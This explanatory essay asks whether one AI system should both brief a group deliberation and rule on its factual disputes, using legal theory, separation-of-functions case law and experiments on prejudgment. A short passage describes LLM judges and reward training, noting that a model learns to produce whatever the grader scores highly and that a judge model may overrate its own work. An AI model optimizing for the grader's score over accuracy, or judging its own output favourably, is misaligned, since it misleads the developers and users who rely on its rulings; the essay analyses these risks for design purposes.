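# Should one AI system both inform a deliberation and judge its factual disputes?

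## Informing and ruling: two roles one AI can hold

Groups now often use an AI system to help them make decisions. It can gather evidence, summarize long documents, answer questions and set out the arguments on each side. When members disagree about a fact, they can also ask the system who is right and treat its answer as final. Whether one system should do both jobs in the same decision is a question of procedure. Lawyers have long debated the same question about people, and AI developers face it whenever they use one model to check another's work.

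In a hypothetical case, a citizens' assembly (a randomly chosen and broadly representative group of residents) is debating whether their town should build a flood barrier. The assembly's AI assistant has written the briefing, which includes the claim that a similar barrier in another town cut flood damage by 40%. One member disputes the figure. Nobody in the room has read the study behind it and time is short, so the chair asks the same assistant to rule on the dispute.

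The flood barrier is fictional, but assemblies of this kind are common. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and related forums worldwide. Their members usually learn about the subject from people. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, for instance, heard a range of experts so that its discussions would start from evidence, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) recounts. AI has begun to take over parts of the work around such meetings, and there is some evidence that it can help. In the experiment behind *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, facilitated groups' discussions but left the choice of candidate to them. With the model facilitating, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) picked the correct candidate, compared with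 32.6% of groups on their own.

*Informing* means supplying evidence, summaries or arguments to the people or systems that will decide, all of which remain open to dispute. *Ruling* means deciding a disputed fact, which the procedure then treats as settled. The assistant was informing when it wrote the briefing, and the chair is now asking it to rule. In a *combined arrangement*, one AI system does both on the same matter. In a *split arrangement*, one AI system informs and another system, a person or a group rules.

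### The player and the scorer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), drew much the same contrast with a game. Many games have no official scorer, so the players apply the scoring rule themselves, and they mostly agree. Suppose such a game then acquires a scorer, along with a rule that the scorer's rulings are final. A player who calls out the score is still applying the scoring rule as best he can, and so is the scorer. But now only the scorer's rulings determine the result, and they do so even when they are wrong.

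Such a ruling is, in Hart's phrase, "though final, not infallible". A ruling that breaks the scoring rule still stands, but it is wrong because the rule has not changed. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses. That scorer could not make a mistake, and a player who stated the score could only be guessing what the scorer would announce.

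In the assembly, "40%" in the briefing is a player's statement. If the assistant repeats "40%" in reply to the chair, it is making a scorer's ruling, even though the words are the same and there is no new evidence. Neither the statement nor the ruling changes how much the damage in the other town actually fell.

Hart accepted that final rulings can be wrong. A scorer may make an honest mistake, be drunk, or cheat, and an appeal to someone higher only moves the problem, because appeals have to end with somebody fallible. So the mere fact that an AI's rulings can be wrong does not count against having it rule, since anyone's rulings can be wrong. An assembly with one afternoon left needs some of its disputes closed, and it has to decide who should close them. Hart also thought that if a game has too many bad rulings, the players either stop accepting them or go on accepting them and are no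 longer playing the same game.

In *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin sorted utterances by what a speaker does in making them. He called one class "verdictives", which deliver a finding, on fact or value, about something hard to be certain of. Juries and umpires produce them. An umpire who gives a batsman out thereby makes him out, but can still be wrong on the evidence, which is also Hart's point. Austin added that verdictives "need not be final" and may be unofficial, and he listed "estimate" along with "rule". He put "inform" and "state" in a different class, the "expositives", which fit an utterance into the course of an argument, though he conceded that the classes overlap.

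To arrive at the 40% in the briefing, somebody had to choose which barrier was similar, which years to compare, and what the floods would have cost with no barrier. In Austin's terms, the figure is already an unofficial verdictive. Informing takes judgement just as ruling does, but a ruling has official standing. Austin also noticed that people who interpret the facts in one way may commit themselves to a verdict in advance, which is roughly the worry about having the same system inform and then rule.

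### Cases near the line

Suppose the chair never asks for a ruling. A member types the question into the assistant, reads that 40% is right, and the group drops the subject. There is good evidence that people defer like this. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot's answer to each, and three of the answers were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two opened non-AI sources for every question, and 63 never did. Whether they checked depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots and hardly at all on the answer in front of them. People who trusted chatbots more tended to do better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Longer exchanges with the same chatbot were associated with somewhat higher accuracy across all the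 questions, though the effect was not statistically significant for the wrong-answer questions alone.

To dispute an answer, a reader needs something to check it against, and answers often provide little. Wack and Warren (2026) found in *Fact-check?* that when users of X asked its chatbot Grok whether a post was true, only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link.

These answers still count as informing, because no procedure stops the reader from arguing with them. Deference alone does not turn an answer into a ruling, but habit can. On Hart's account, people show that they accept a rule partly by criticising those who depart from it. If members of the assembly start to groan at anyone who keeps arguing after the assistant has answered, they have made the assistant their scorer, even though they never voted to do so.

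A summary that leaves out the disputed point is a harder case. Suppose the assistant summarizes the day's discussion and omits the objection to the 40% figure. It has not decided anything. If the members vote with their own notes in front of them and can put the objection back, the summary is merely a bad one. But if only the summary goes to a drafting group that did not hear the discussion, that group will take the figure as undisputed. The omission then has the effect of a ruling, and no one knows there is anything to challenge. The remedy is to keep summaries correctable. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, which worked in seven languages, gave members AI summaries in their own language after a facilitator had reviewed them. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of that use, as a first pass for the group to revise, but warn against handing a model's summary back to the group as "what you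 said".

The briefing might also include a confidence score, such as "40%, confidence 0.9". That score is an appraisal, and so a verdictive, but it is unofficial and members can dispute it. They may not do so. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of factuality indicators for chatbots, neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise, and they did not check answers consistently. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), which studied the effects of detail and confidence in AI answers, participants' agreement with the AI on factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its response, and their beliefs moved towards the ends of the scale. The AI in that task was always right, so the movement was an improvement, but the study could not measure how far a confident wrong figure would have moved people.

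None of this makes the score a ruling. It would become one if the assembly's software applied a threshold, for example by closing discussion of every claim scored above 0.8, whatever the designers called the score.

### Language models, judges and rewards

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to act as an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Many assistants can also search the web, but the model itself has no separate store of verified facts, and the same process can produce a correct figure or a plausible false one.

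The same kind of program can also assess things, since a grade is text too. An *LLM judge* is a language model that someone uses to assess answers, claims or arguments, usually against some criteria, by producing a score, a label or a choice. In their own study, Wack and Warren had Anthropic's model Claude sort Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and had two people sort 100 of the same replies as a check. The two people agreed with each other on 84% of them, and each agreed with Claude on 74%. Nearly all the disagreement was over what counted as mixed. Where a person and Claude had both chosen true or false, they agreed at least 96% of the time. The study's counts are based on Claude's labels, so for the purposes of the study those labels were rulings.

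A judge's score can have a more direct effect when AI models are trained. A *reward* is a number assigned to a model's output during training, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm compares each score with the average. If four draft briefings score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm makes drafts like the first more likely, changes little for the second, and makes drafts like the third and fourth less likely, especially the fourth. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another language model.

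No one in that loop disputes a score. The score is a ruling in the full sense, closer to Hart's game of scorer's discretion than to cricket. The developers have a standard in mind, such as accuracy, but the algorithm uses only the score. Over many rounds the model gets better at producing whatever the grader scores highly, much like a player in Hart's game who can only guess how the scorer will rule.

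### Where the two roles meet

Designers differ on how much AI should do in discussions among people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) would limit AI to a supporting role and leave participants to reach the conclusions themselves. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposed assistant that checks facts, summarises feedback, detects contradictions and builds arguments. Nothing in that list makes the fact-check final, but a chair in a hurry could easily treat it that way.

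In the oversight of AI models, one model produces work, often with reasons why it is correct, and a model grades it. The roles are combined if the same model does both. Researchers have also tried separating the roles by having one or two models argue before a separate judge. A grader that makes systematic errors during training can affect everything the trained model later writes, whereas a bad ruling in an assembly spoils one decision.

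The remaining setting is content moderation. A user posts the 40% figure on a social platform, and the platform's model informs readers by attaching a note with context. The user complains that the note is wrong, and the platform has a model rule on the complaint. If the same model wrote the note, the user is in the same position as the member of the assembly, but with no chair to appeal to and no audience in the room.

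### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Ruling, as defined above, is for disputed facts, such as whether a barrier cut flood damage by 40%, which records could in principle settle. Records can't settle whether a safer old town is worth the loss of the riverside meadows. That is a dispute about values, and it is the assembly's job to weigh it. Austin's scheme also makes this distinction. It classes judging that something is so as a verdictive, and groups deciding that something is to be so with orders and votes.

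Many real disputes mix the two, including the one over the 40% figure. Suppose that a typical flood in the other town used to cause 100 million euros of damage and now causes 60 million, a cut of 40%. Suppose also that such a flood used to reach 1,000 homes and now reaches 900, a cut of only 10%, because the barrier mainly protects an expensive waterfront. Both figures are correct. A member who disputes the 40% may accept the arithmetic but object to a measure that counts one villa for more than several flats.

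An assistant that rules "40% is correct" also decides whose losses count, while appearing only to settle a fact. A better ruling would confirm the 40% for damage in money, give the 10% for homes, and leave the choice of measure to the members. Disputes can't always be separated this neatly into questions of fact and value. Austin, who wanted to undermine that distinction, described verdicts as being about one or the other "so far as these are distinguishable".

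### Reasons for and against splitting

There are several reasons to give the ruling to someone else. An assistant that has already put 40% in its briefing may let that figure influence how it reads the member's objection. A language model acting as judge may overrate its own writing. The assistant may also repeat whatever error led it to a wrong figure, and a second system helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. The informer chooses what members hear and how it is worded, so if it also rules, it influences both the argument and the outcome. Finally, a member who thinks the ruling is wrong needs to be able to complain to someone other than whoever made it.

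There are also reasons to let one assistant do both. The assistant that wrote the briefing already has the sources and may be the best-informed party. Using a second system or a human panel takes time and money that a small dispute may not justify. A second model with the same blind spots would make the ruling look independent without making it more likely to be right.

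## What the law forbids when investigators also decide

A federal agency in the United States may receive a complaint, investigate it, bring the charge and then decide whether the charge is true. Congress limited this practice in 1946 with the Administrative Procedure Act. The limit, now in paragraph (d) of *5 U.S.C. § 554. Adjudications*, bars anyone who investigates or prosecutes a case for an agency from taking part in deciding that case or a factually related one, and from advising whoever does decide it. Lawyers call this *separation of functions*. The investigator can still appear as a witness or as counsel, but only in public proceedings, where the other side can answer.

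The official who runs the hearing is usually an administrative law judge, an agency employee who hears cases. This official also may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part, and may not work under the supervision of investigators or prosecutors.

The rule applies only where a statute requires the agency to decide on a formal record after a hearing. It does not cover decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections, or matters that a court will later try afresh. Paragraph (d) also exempts first-time licence applications and disputes over the rates and practices of public utilities and carriers. The biggest exemption is for "the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency". Commissioners can therefore approve an investigation, approve the charge and then decide the case, but staff who investigate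 or prosecute a case may not help decide it.

### What the rule was for

In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that Congress had wanted to curtail the practice of having the same person or agency act as both prosecutor and judge. Immigration officials had arrested Wong, a Chinese sailor, for overstaying his shore leave. The inspector who presided at his deportation hearing had not investigated his case, but inspectors took turns investigating and presiding, so colleagues might judge each other's cases. There was no separate prosecutor at the hearing, so the regulations also required the presiding inspector to question Wong, cross-examine Wong's witnesses and present the evidence for the charge. He might also have to add a charge and then hear it. The Court held that the hearing violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress exempted deportation hearings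 later that year, but later courts kept relying on the Court's account of the rule's purpose.

That account came largely from government committees. In 1937 one of them wrote that agency decisions were suspected of being "rationalizations of the preliminary findings" that the agency, as prosecutor, had presented to itself. Another, reporting on the immigration service in 1940, thought an impartial hearing "psychologically improbable if not impossible" when the presiding officer had to appraise a case and also make it as strong as possible. A third, in 1941, called the problem with investigators "personal psychological" and concluded that agencies could solve it by isolating the people concerned. This is why the Act separates staff within an agency instead of breaking up the agency. The immigration service objected that the change would cost money. The Court agreed but gave the objection no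 weight, because Congress had already decided that fairness justified the expense.

The 1941 committee worried that investigators who help to decide a case are likely to bring in facts they learned privately, which no witness swore to and nobody could rebut. It also worried that they may have developed a "will to win". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, based its decision in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980) on both concerns.

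Grolier sold encyclopedias door to door, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had charged it with deceptive practices. Late in the hearings, the judge disclosed that he had advised one of the FTC's commissioners from 1963 to 1971, when the agency was investigating Grolier on and off. He said he didn't recall working on any matter involving the company. Grolier wanted the court to presume that he knew about every investigation from those years. The FTC replied that an adviser was never an investigator, so the rule did not apply to him, whatever he had done. The court rejected both positions. It held that working at the agency during those years did not disqualify the judge. But if he had been close enough to the case to gain information outside the hearing, he was disqualified whatever his job title, and "his current inability to recall that information is irrelevant". The court sent the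 case back because the FTC had refused to disclose anything about his involvement.

### The doctor and the medical board

Section 554(d) is a statute that binds federal agencies, and Congress can change it. The Constitution's guarantee of due process (fair procedure before the government takes away someone's life, liberty or property) also binds the states, but it requires less. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975).

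Duane Larkin, a doctor, performed abortions at an office in Milwaukee. In the summer of 1973 Wisconsin's medical examining board, made up of practising physicians, investigated him at a closed hearing. His lawyer could attend but could not cross-examine witnesses. In September the board announced a second, adversarial hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence over allegations that he had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions and split fees. A federal court stopped that hearing because, it said, the board could not fairly judge charges that came out of its own investigation. The board instead held another investigative session, issued written findings that there was probable cause to believe Larkin had broken the law, and sent them to the district attorney.

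The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the board. It accepted that agencies, like courts, must be impartial, and that some situations carry too much risk of bias whatever the individual judge is like, such as when the judge has money at stake or has been the target of a party's abuse. But a challenger who objects only to the combination of investigating and judging has a "much more difficult burden". The challenger must overcome a presumption that officials are honest and show that, given "psychological tendencies and human weakness", the combination creates so great a risk of actual bias or prejudgment that due process forbids it.

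Larkin could not show this, partly because combining investigation and decision was so common. Social Security examiners both develop the facts of a disability claim and decide it. In an earlier case, members of the FTC had investigated the cement industry's pricing, and some had called it illegal. The Court still let the FTC decide the case, since the industry could present as much contrary evidence as it liked. Judges issue arrest warrants and then try the people arrested. The Court stressed that a finding of probable cause answers a different question from a final decision. The board could clear Larkin after hearing his side without admitting a mistake, because it would have learned more by then.

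The ruling's limits matter more for AI than its result does. The Court said there would be a serious problem if the board's first view in practice "foreclosed fair and effective consideration" at the later hearing. It also left judges free to find an intolerable risk on particular facts. In a footnote, it distinguished cases where an official reviews his own earlier *decision*, which raise "problems that are not present here". The Court had already held that when the law requires a review, someone other than the original decision-maker must do it.

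Meanwhile, the board had found an easy way to separate investigating from deciding. After the lower court ruled against it, the board began assigning each new case to one member to investigate and keeping the other members out of the investigation.

### When earlier involvement is enough

Unlike Larkin, whose judges had investigated him, Terrance Williams faced a judge who had helped prosecute him. During Williams's murder trial in Philadelphia, the district attorney, Ronald Castille, read a short memo from the trial prosecutor and wrote "Approved to proceed on the death penalty" at the bottom. A lower court later found that the trial prosecutor had hidden evidence, and it set the death sentence aside. When that ruling was appealed, almost thirty years after the trial, Castille was chief justice of Pennsylvania. He refused to step aside and joined his colleagues in restoring the sentence.

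In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that due process bars a judge from sitting if he earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" in the defendant's case. The majority invoked the maxim that no man can be a judge in his own case, which the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has criticised as too sweeping. It also quoted *Withrow* on the risk that officials become "so psychologically wedded" to their earlier position that they avoid seeming to have been wrong, a risk the Court had thought tolerable in that case. Castille's participation violated due process even though his vote had made no difference to the result, because he might have swayed the other judges. The new rule is narrow, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* noted. It covers former prosecutors who were involved in a critical decision, and leaves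 *Withrow* standing for boards that both investigate and decide.

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further. In *Piersack v. Belgium* (1982), it split the European Convention on Human Rights' requirement of an "impartial tribunal" into two tests. Under the subjective test, the court looks for actual bias in the particular judge and presumes there is none until someone proves otherwise. Under the objective test, it asks whether the judge's position offers enough guarantees "to exclude any legitimate doubt", so a judge who passes the subjective test can still fail this one.

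The judge who presided at Christian Piersack's murder trial had earlier headed the section of the Brussels prosecutor's office that handled the case. Piersack himself praised the judge's personal impartiality. Nobody established how much the judge had done on the file, and the Strasbourg court said it didn't need to know. His old job had given him authority over the prosecutors in charge, and the public could reasonably be uneasy about that. The American court in *Grolier* required proof of actual involvement before it would disqualify anyone. For the Strasbourg court, it was enough that the judge's former office might have required him to deal with the case, although the court refused to bar former prosecutors from cases handled by colleagues they had nothing to do with.

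### The investigating judge

The hardest case for a strict rule against combining investigating and judging is an official whom several European legal systems created to do some of each. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984) describes the Belgian version at the time. An investigating judge belonged to the trial court but gathered evidence before trial. He could question the accused, search premises, seize documents and order an arrest, and he was legally required to look for evidence on both sides. He then reported to another judge, without giving an opinion on guilt, and that judge decided whether there should be a trial.

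An investigating judge is a better match for a neutral AI assistant than a prosecutor is, because his task is to inform fairly and he makes rulings along the way. Belgian law also let him join the bench at the trial. One did so in the case of Albert De Cubber, a sales manager whom the prosecution accused, with fourteen others, of several hundred offences. The trial took two half-days, after an investigation that had lasted more than two years.

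Belgium argued that an investigating judge was not an opponent of the accused. The Strasbourg court accepted that this argument had force but still found a violation. The judge had investigated in secret, without the two sides present, and had ordered De Cubber's detention and questioned him repeatedly. He knew the file far better than the other two judges did, so he might arrive with "a pre-formed opinion" and dominate their discussion. The trial court might also have to review whether his investigative steps were lawful. Belgium added that its smaller courts had too few judges to separate the roles, but the court answered that states must organise their courts so that they can comply with the Convention.

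In *De Cubber*, a judge's detailed knowledge of the evidence was a reason to keep him off the bench, because the other judges would find it hard to contradict him. This is a problem for the argument that the assistant should rule because it knows the evidence best.

Later cases distinguished between kinds of pretrial involvement. In *Hauschildt v. Denmark* (1989), heard by the European Court of Human Rights, the trial judge had repeatedly ordered the accused kept in custody before trial. That alone would have been acceptable, since suspicion is not a finding of guilt. But nine of the orders relied on a provision that required a "particularly confirmed suspicion", which officials had explained as a very high degree of clarity about guilt. The court found a violation because the difference between applying that test and reaching a verdict had become "tenuous". Denmark changed its law in 1990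 to keep judges who had made such orders out of the trial, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Resolution DH (91)9* (1991). In *Padovani v Italy* (1993), by contrast, a magistrate had taken only summary investigative steps before judging the case, and the same court found no justified fear of bias.

A judge may still look for evidence. The president of a Belgian assize court, which tries the most serious crimes with a jury, could call witnesses and demand documents on his own initiative during the trial, with the accused present. The court in *De Cubber* was troubled that a judge had instead investigated in secret and then tried the case already knowing what he had found.

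### Which reasons survive without a career or pride

The legal reasons for separating investigation from decision don't all apply equally when the decider is a machine. Prejudgment seems the most human of them. Castille had told voters that he "sent 45 people to death rows", and a ruling for Williams would have reflected badly on his old office. An AI assistant has no election to win and no former colleagues to protect. If the legal objection were only to ambition and embarrassment, it would mostly not apply to an AI.

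But some of the bias the courts feared does not depend on vanity. The 1940 committee's complaint was about an assigned task, and a model can be assigned one too. If the town's engineers instruct an assistant to make the strongest case for the flood barrier, and the chair then asks it whether the 40% figure is right, the assistant has the same two jobs as the presiding inspector. Even a neutral assistant may be swayed by its briefing, since the briefing may be part of the text it reads before it answers. Whether gathering evidence has this effect on people or models is a question for experiments, and the judges in these cases cited none.

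*Hauschildt* suggests gauging how serious the danger is by comparing the earlier question with the later one. The board in *Larkin* had found only probable cause. The assembly's briefing stated that the barrier cut damage by 40%, and the assistant would now have to rule on that same claim, so it could not use the defence that worked for the board. An assistant that had written "one study reports 40%; we have not checked its method" would have less to defend when the dispute arose.

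The presumption of honesty also suits an AI model poorly. Courts presume that officials are honest partly because they can't rerun a medical board to see what it would have decided without its investigation. But an assembly's organisers could rerun a model, giving it the same dispute a hundred times with its briefing in view and a hundred times without, and compare the rulings. Since that test is easy to run, it makes little sense to presume that the briefing has no effect.

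Relying on information the parties never saw is a separate problem, and it applies fully to AI because it doesn't depend on the decision-maker's psychology. In an older case that Larkin relied on, a judge had questioned witnesses in secret and then convicted them of contempt, very likely drawing on his own impressions of what had happened. The Supreme Court objected that nobody could test those impressions by cross-examination. An assistant that rules on the 40% may draw on material the members can't see and so can't answer, such as web pages it read while preparing the briefing, instructions from the company that runs it, or something it absorbed in training.

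An AI model has one advantage over the judge in *Grolier*. A person who says he has forgotten a file may still be influenced by it, but a fresh session of the same model does not contain what the first session read unless someone has saved it and passed it on. Clearing the session does not remove what the model learned in training, though. Giving the dispute to another model would not fully solve that problem, because the other model has its own training, which nobody involved can inspect. This concern is at least as strong a reason to show the evidence as to change the judge.

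Whether a ruling appears fair depends on how it looks to the people who have to live with it, whatever the decider's state of mind. A member who challenges the assistant's figure and then hears the assistant uphold it has much the same reason for unease as De Cubber had. But the Strasbourg court did not treat unease as decisive; the fear has to be objectively justified. If repeated tests showed that a model ruled the same way with and without its briefing, the fear of prejudgment would lose much of its basis, though the worry about unseen evidence would remain. The stakes also differ, since De Cubber faced years in prison. The same court had allowed professional disciplinary bodies to make first decisions that fell short of full impartiality, provided that a proper court could then reconsider both the facts and the law. An assembly arguing over one figure could reasonably adopt that more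 relaxed standard if it also provided for such a second hearing.

### AI in the courtroom

Rules about AI in courts mostly concern whether a human decides, and less whether the same system both investigates and decides. Annex III of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in June 2024, classes as "high-risk" systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular set of facts, along with similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that AI may support a judge's decision-making but "should not replace it", and that a human must make the final decision. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but do not themselves prohibit anything. EU rules also bar platforms from deciding complaints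 about content moderation by automated means alone.

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply to these systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

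Courts differ in how they use AI. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) reports that judges in the United States, Britain and Australia use AI in bail and sentencing decisions but resist using it for the core work of judging. In Shenzhen, China, large language models help judges write their decisions.

Suppose an AI system assembles the evidence against someone and drafts the judgment, and a human judge reads and signs it. A human has made the final decision, in keeping with recital 61, but § 554(d) would not let a human investigator do what the system did, because it bars investigators from advising on the decision as well as from making it.

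## Prejudgment: whether gathering evidence biases the decider

Judges and committees have mostly assumed that someone who investigates a case may later misread it. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller tried to explain why this might happen in his talk *The Adversary System* (1961). His explanation doesn't require the investigator to be ambitious, lazy or dishonest.

Fuller argued that a judge who questions witnesses needs some idea of what happened in order to choose what to ask and decide which answers matter. The judge therefore forms a working theory early on, usually a familiar one, because people tend to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". From then on, evidence that fits the theory makes a strong impression and evidence against it gets less attention, so a theory meant to organise the inquiry gradually becomes a verdict. Fuller's remedy was to have two opposed advocates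 run the inquiry and choose the questions, so that the judge can manage without a theory until both have finished.

Judges in continental Europe traditionally do most of the questioning, and they prepare by reading a file that summarises what each witness knows. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, Damaska thought such a judge would inevitably form hypotheses, which would influence both what the judge asked and how the judge interpreted the answers. He added that judges usually know about this danger, which reduces it, and that even psychologists believed in it largely on intuition.

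The assembly's assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it first finds an engineering report that attributes a 40% cut in flood damage to the other town's barrier. It then searches for and finds more material on how barriers reduce damage. When a member objects that the years after construction were unusually dry, the assistant already has an explanation for the reduced damage, so it treats the objection as a minor caveat.

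### One presenter or two

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested Fuller's remedy in 1972. They asked college students to judge whether a man who reacted violently to an assault in a tavern had acted lawfully. All the students heard the same fifty short statements of fact, half favourable to the man and half damaging. Some heard all fifty from one person, while others heard the damaging facts from a "prosecution" and the favourable ones from a "defense". The experimenters had led half the students to expect guilt beforehand. According to Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review*, they did this by reading those students a series of similar cases, in most of which the act was unlawful.

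Students without the planted expectation reached similar verdicts under both arrangements. Students who had it convicted more often when one person presented everything. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging facts.

This gives some support for having two advocates, but it doesn't show that investigating biases anyone, because none of the students investigated. They got their expectation from the experimenters and then listened. Damaska also objected that the students received the statements as established facts, so they had no evidence to weigh, and the exercise resembled closing arguments more than a trial. He added that the exercise had no right answer, so the students who followed their bias may have been correct and the ones who resisted it mistaken.

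Diamond and Zeisel objected that real American and European trials differ much less than the two laboratory versions did. They also suggested that the second presenter helped because listeners expect advocates to slant things and so discount what they hear, whereas they may be less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. If so, the benefit came from the listeners' suspicion, and an assistant that sounds neutral would not arouse much of it.

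### Judges who had read the file

German researchers came closer to testing whether investigating a case biases the person who decides it. In German criminal cases, a judge reads the prosecution's file, decides whether the case should go to trial, and may then sit at that trial. The law professor Bernd Schünemann and colleagues at Mannheim suspected that this produced an "inertia effect", in which people underrate information that contradicts their earlier hypothesis and overrate information that supports it. Barton (1993), in *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes*, described their experiments to defence lawyers.

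In one experiment, 45 participants read either an incriminating file or an ambiguous one and said whether they would open a trial. They all then read the same trial record, written to leave guilt uncertain. Those who had seen the incriminating file convicted more often and felt surer of their verdicts.

In another experiment, 35 judges and prosecutors read a long trial record on a computer. Some had received the full investigation file a few days earlier. Everyone who had read the file convicted, a significantly higher rate than in the group that hadn't. The file readers also remembered the testimony of a defence witness, who appeared near the end of the trial, less well and attributed things to him that he had never said.

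The higher conviction rates are weaker evidence of the distortion Fuller described than the memory errors are. Someone who took the information in an incriminating file into account could convict more often without misreading the trial testimony. That might break a rule about what counts as evidence, but it would not be the distortion Fuller described. The memory errors are harder to explain this way, because both groups had the same testimony.

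In a third experiment, 34 trainee lawyers all read the file. For some of them, the trial ended with a surprise witness who accused the prosecution's witnesses of lying and plotting against the defendant. Of these trainees, 80% convicted, compared with 68% of those who never heard the witness. In groups this small, that is a difference of about two people, which is too few to conclude that defence witnesses make conviction more likely. Oddly, though, the trainees who heard the accusation also rated the main prosecution witnesses as significantly more credible.

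The effect also has limits. Schünemann's first attempt failed, he said, because the evidence wasn't ambiguous enough. Barton thought the effect would be weak or absent where reliable evidence, such as forensic results, settled the matter. The witnesses in the trainee experiment were prison inmates, whom readers could either believe or doubt. This evidence suggests that an assistant's earlier view should matter little in a dispute over the barrier's height, which someone can measure. It should matter more in a dispute over the 40% figure, which depends on an estimate of what the floods would have cost with no barrier.

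### Reading, deciding and taking sides

People can start to favour one side without investigating or holding any office. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes experiments in which Carlson and Russo gave 126 students the papers from a mock civil case and 122 students those from a mock criminal one. As they read, the students noted which side each piece of evidence supported and which verdict they favoured. Their leanings affected how they read new evidence, even though they had all watched a court video warning jurors against hasty conclusions.

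This result complicates the case for splitting the roles, because a separate judge also has to read the evidence in some order and may lean one way before finishing it. The split reduces prejudgment only if the informer has some bias that a fresh reader of the same material would lack.

One possible source of bias is having already made a decision. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, studied 40 Swedish prosecutors and found their assessments reasonably balanced before and during the decision to prosecute. The prosecutors became more inclined to confirm guilt after pressing charges, but investigating alone had not had this effect. When the suspect was under arrest, students given the same task leaned towards guilt throughout, so professional experience may have protected the prosecutors until they pressed charges.

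In an experiment described in Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science*, judges who had denied a defendant bail themselves were almost three times as likely to convict as judges who had learned that a colleague denied it. This comparison held more constant, since both groups knew the defendant was in custody and differed in who had made the decision. Selection may explain part of the gap, because the judges who denied bail presumably already found the case strong. Even so, this study is the closest of these to the chair's choice between asking the assistant that wrote "40%" and asking someone who has only read it.

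*The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role also biases people towards their own side, including in how they interpret the evidence. The 1941 committee had assumed the same. Mintz (1998), in *Administrative Separation of Functions*, quotes its remark that someone "who has buried himself in one side of an issue" can't judge it dispassionately. Fuller's opposed advocates are therefore no less biased than his investigator, and if the arrangement works, it is because neither advocate decides the case.

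None of these experiments compared people who had gathered evidence with people who received the same evidence from someone else. They support disqualifying anyone who has publicly decided the question or argued one side of it from ruling on it, but they give much less reason to disqualify a researcher who has collected documents and reached no conclusion.

### Why one searcher may stop halfway

Fuller's investigator finds the contrary evidence but underrates it. An investigator might also never look for it. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in *Advocates* (1999) how this can happen even to an investigator who interprets evidence correctly, if the investigator's pay depends on the final decision.

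Suppose the assembly hires a consultant to look for evidence for and against the barrier. The assembly will build the barrier if only favourable evidence turns up, reject it if only unfavourable evidence turns up, and postpone the decision if it gets both or neither. Each search costs the consultant €1,000 of work and has a 30% chance of finding something.

The assembly can't see how hard the consultant looked, so it ties the fee to the result. It offers a bonus if it ends up deciding either way. A bonus for postponing would reward doing nothing, since the assembly postpones when nobody searches. One search earns the bonus 30% of the time. Two searches earn it 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because when both succeed the findings cancel out and the assembly postpones. The second search therefore adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to reach about €8,300 to justify the €1,000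 of work. On average the assembly then pays €3,500 for work that cost €2,000.

Now suppose the assembly hires two consultants, and pays one if it builds and the other if it rejects the plan. Each earns a bonus when their own search succeeds and the rival's fails, which happens 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). A bonus of about €4,800 is enough to make each of them search, so the assembly pays €2,000 on average for both searches.

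The single consultant becomes less useful as evidence gets easier to find. If *p* is the chance that a search succeeds, the second search adds *p*(1 − 2*p*) to the chance of a bonus. At *p* = 0.5 that is zero, so no bonus is large enough to motivate the second search. The problem is worse if the consultant can finish one search before starting the other. After finding favourable evidence, the consultant has an incentive to stop searching and to conceal any unfavourable evidence that turns up anyway.

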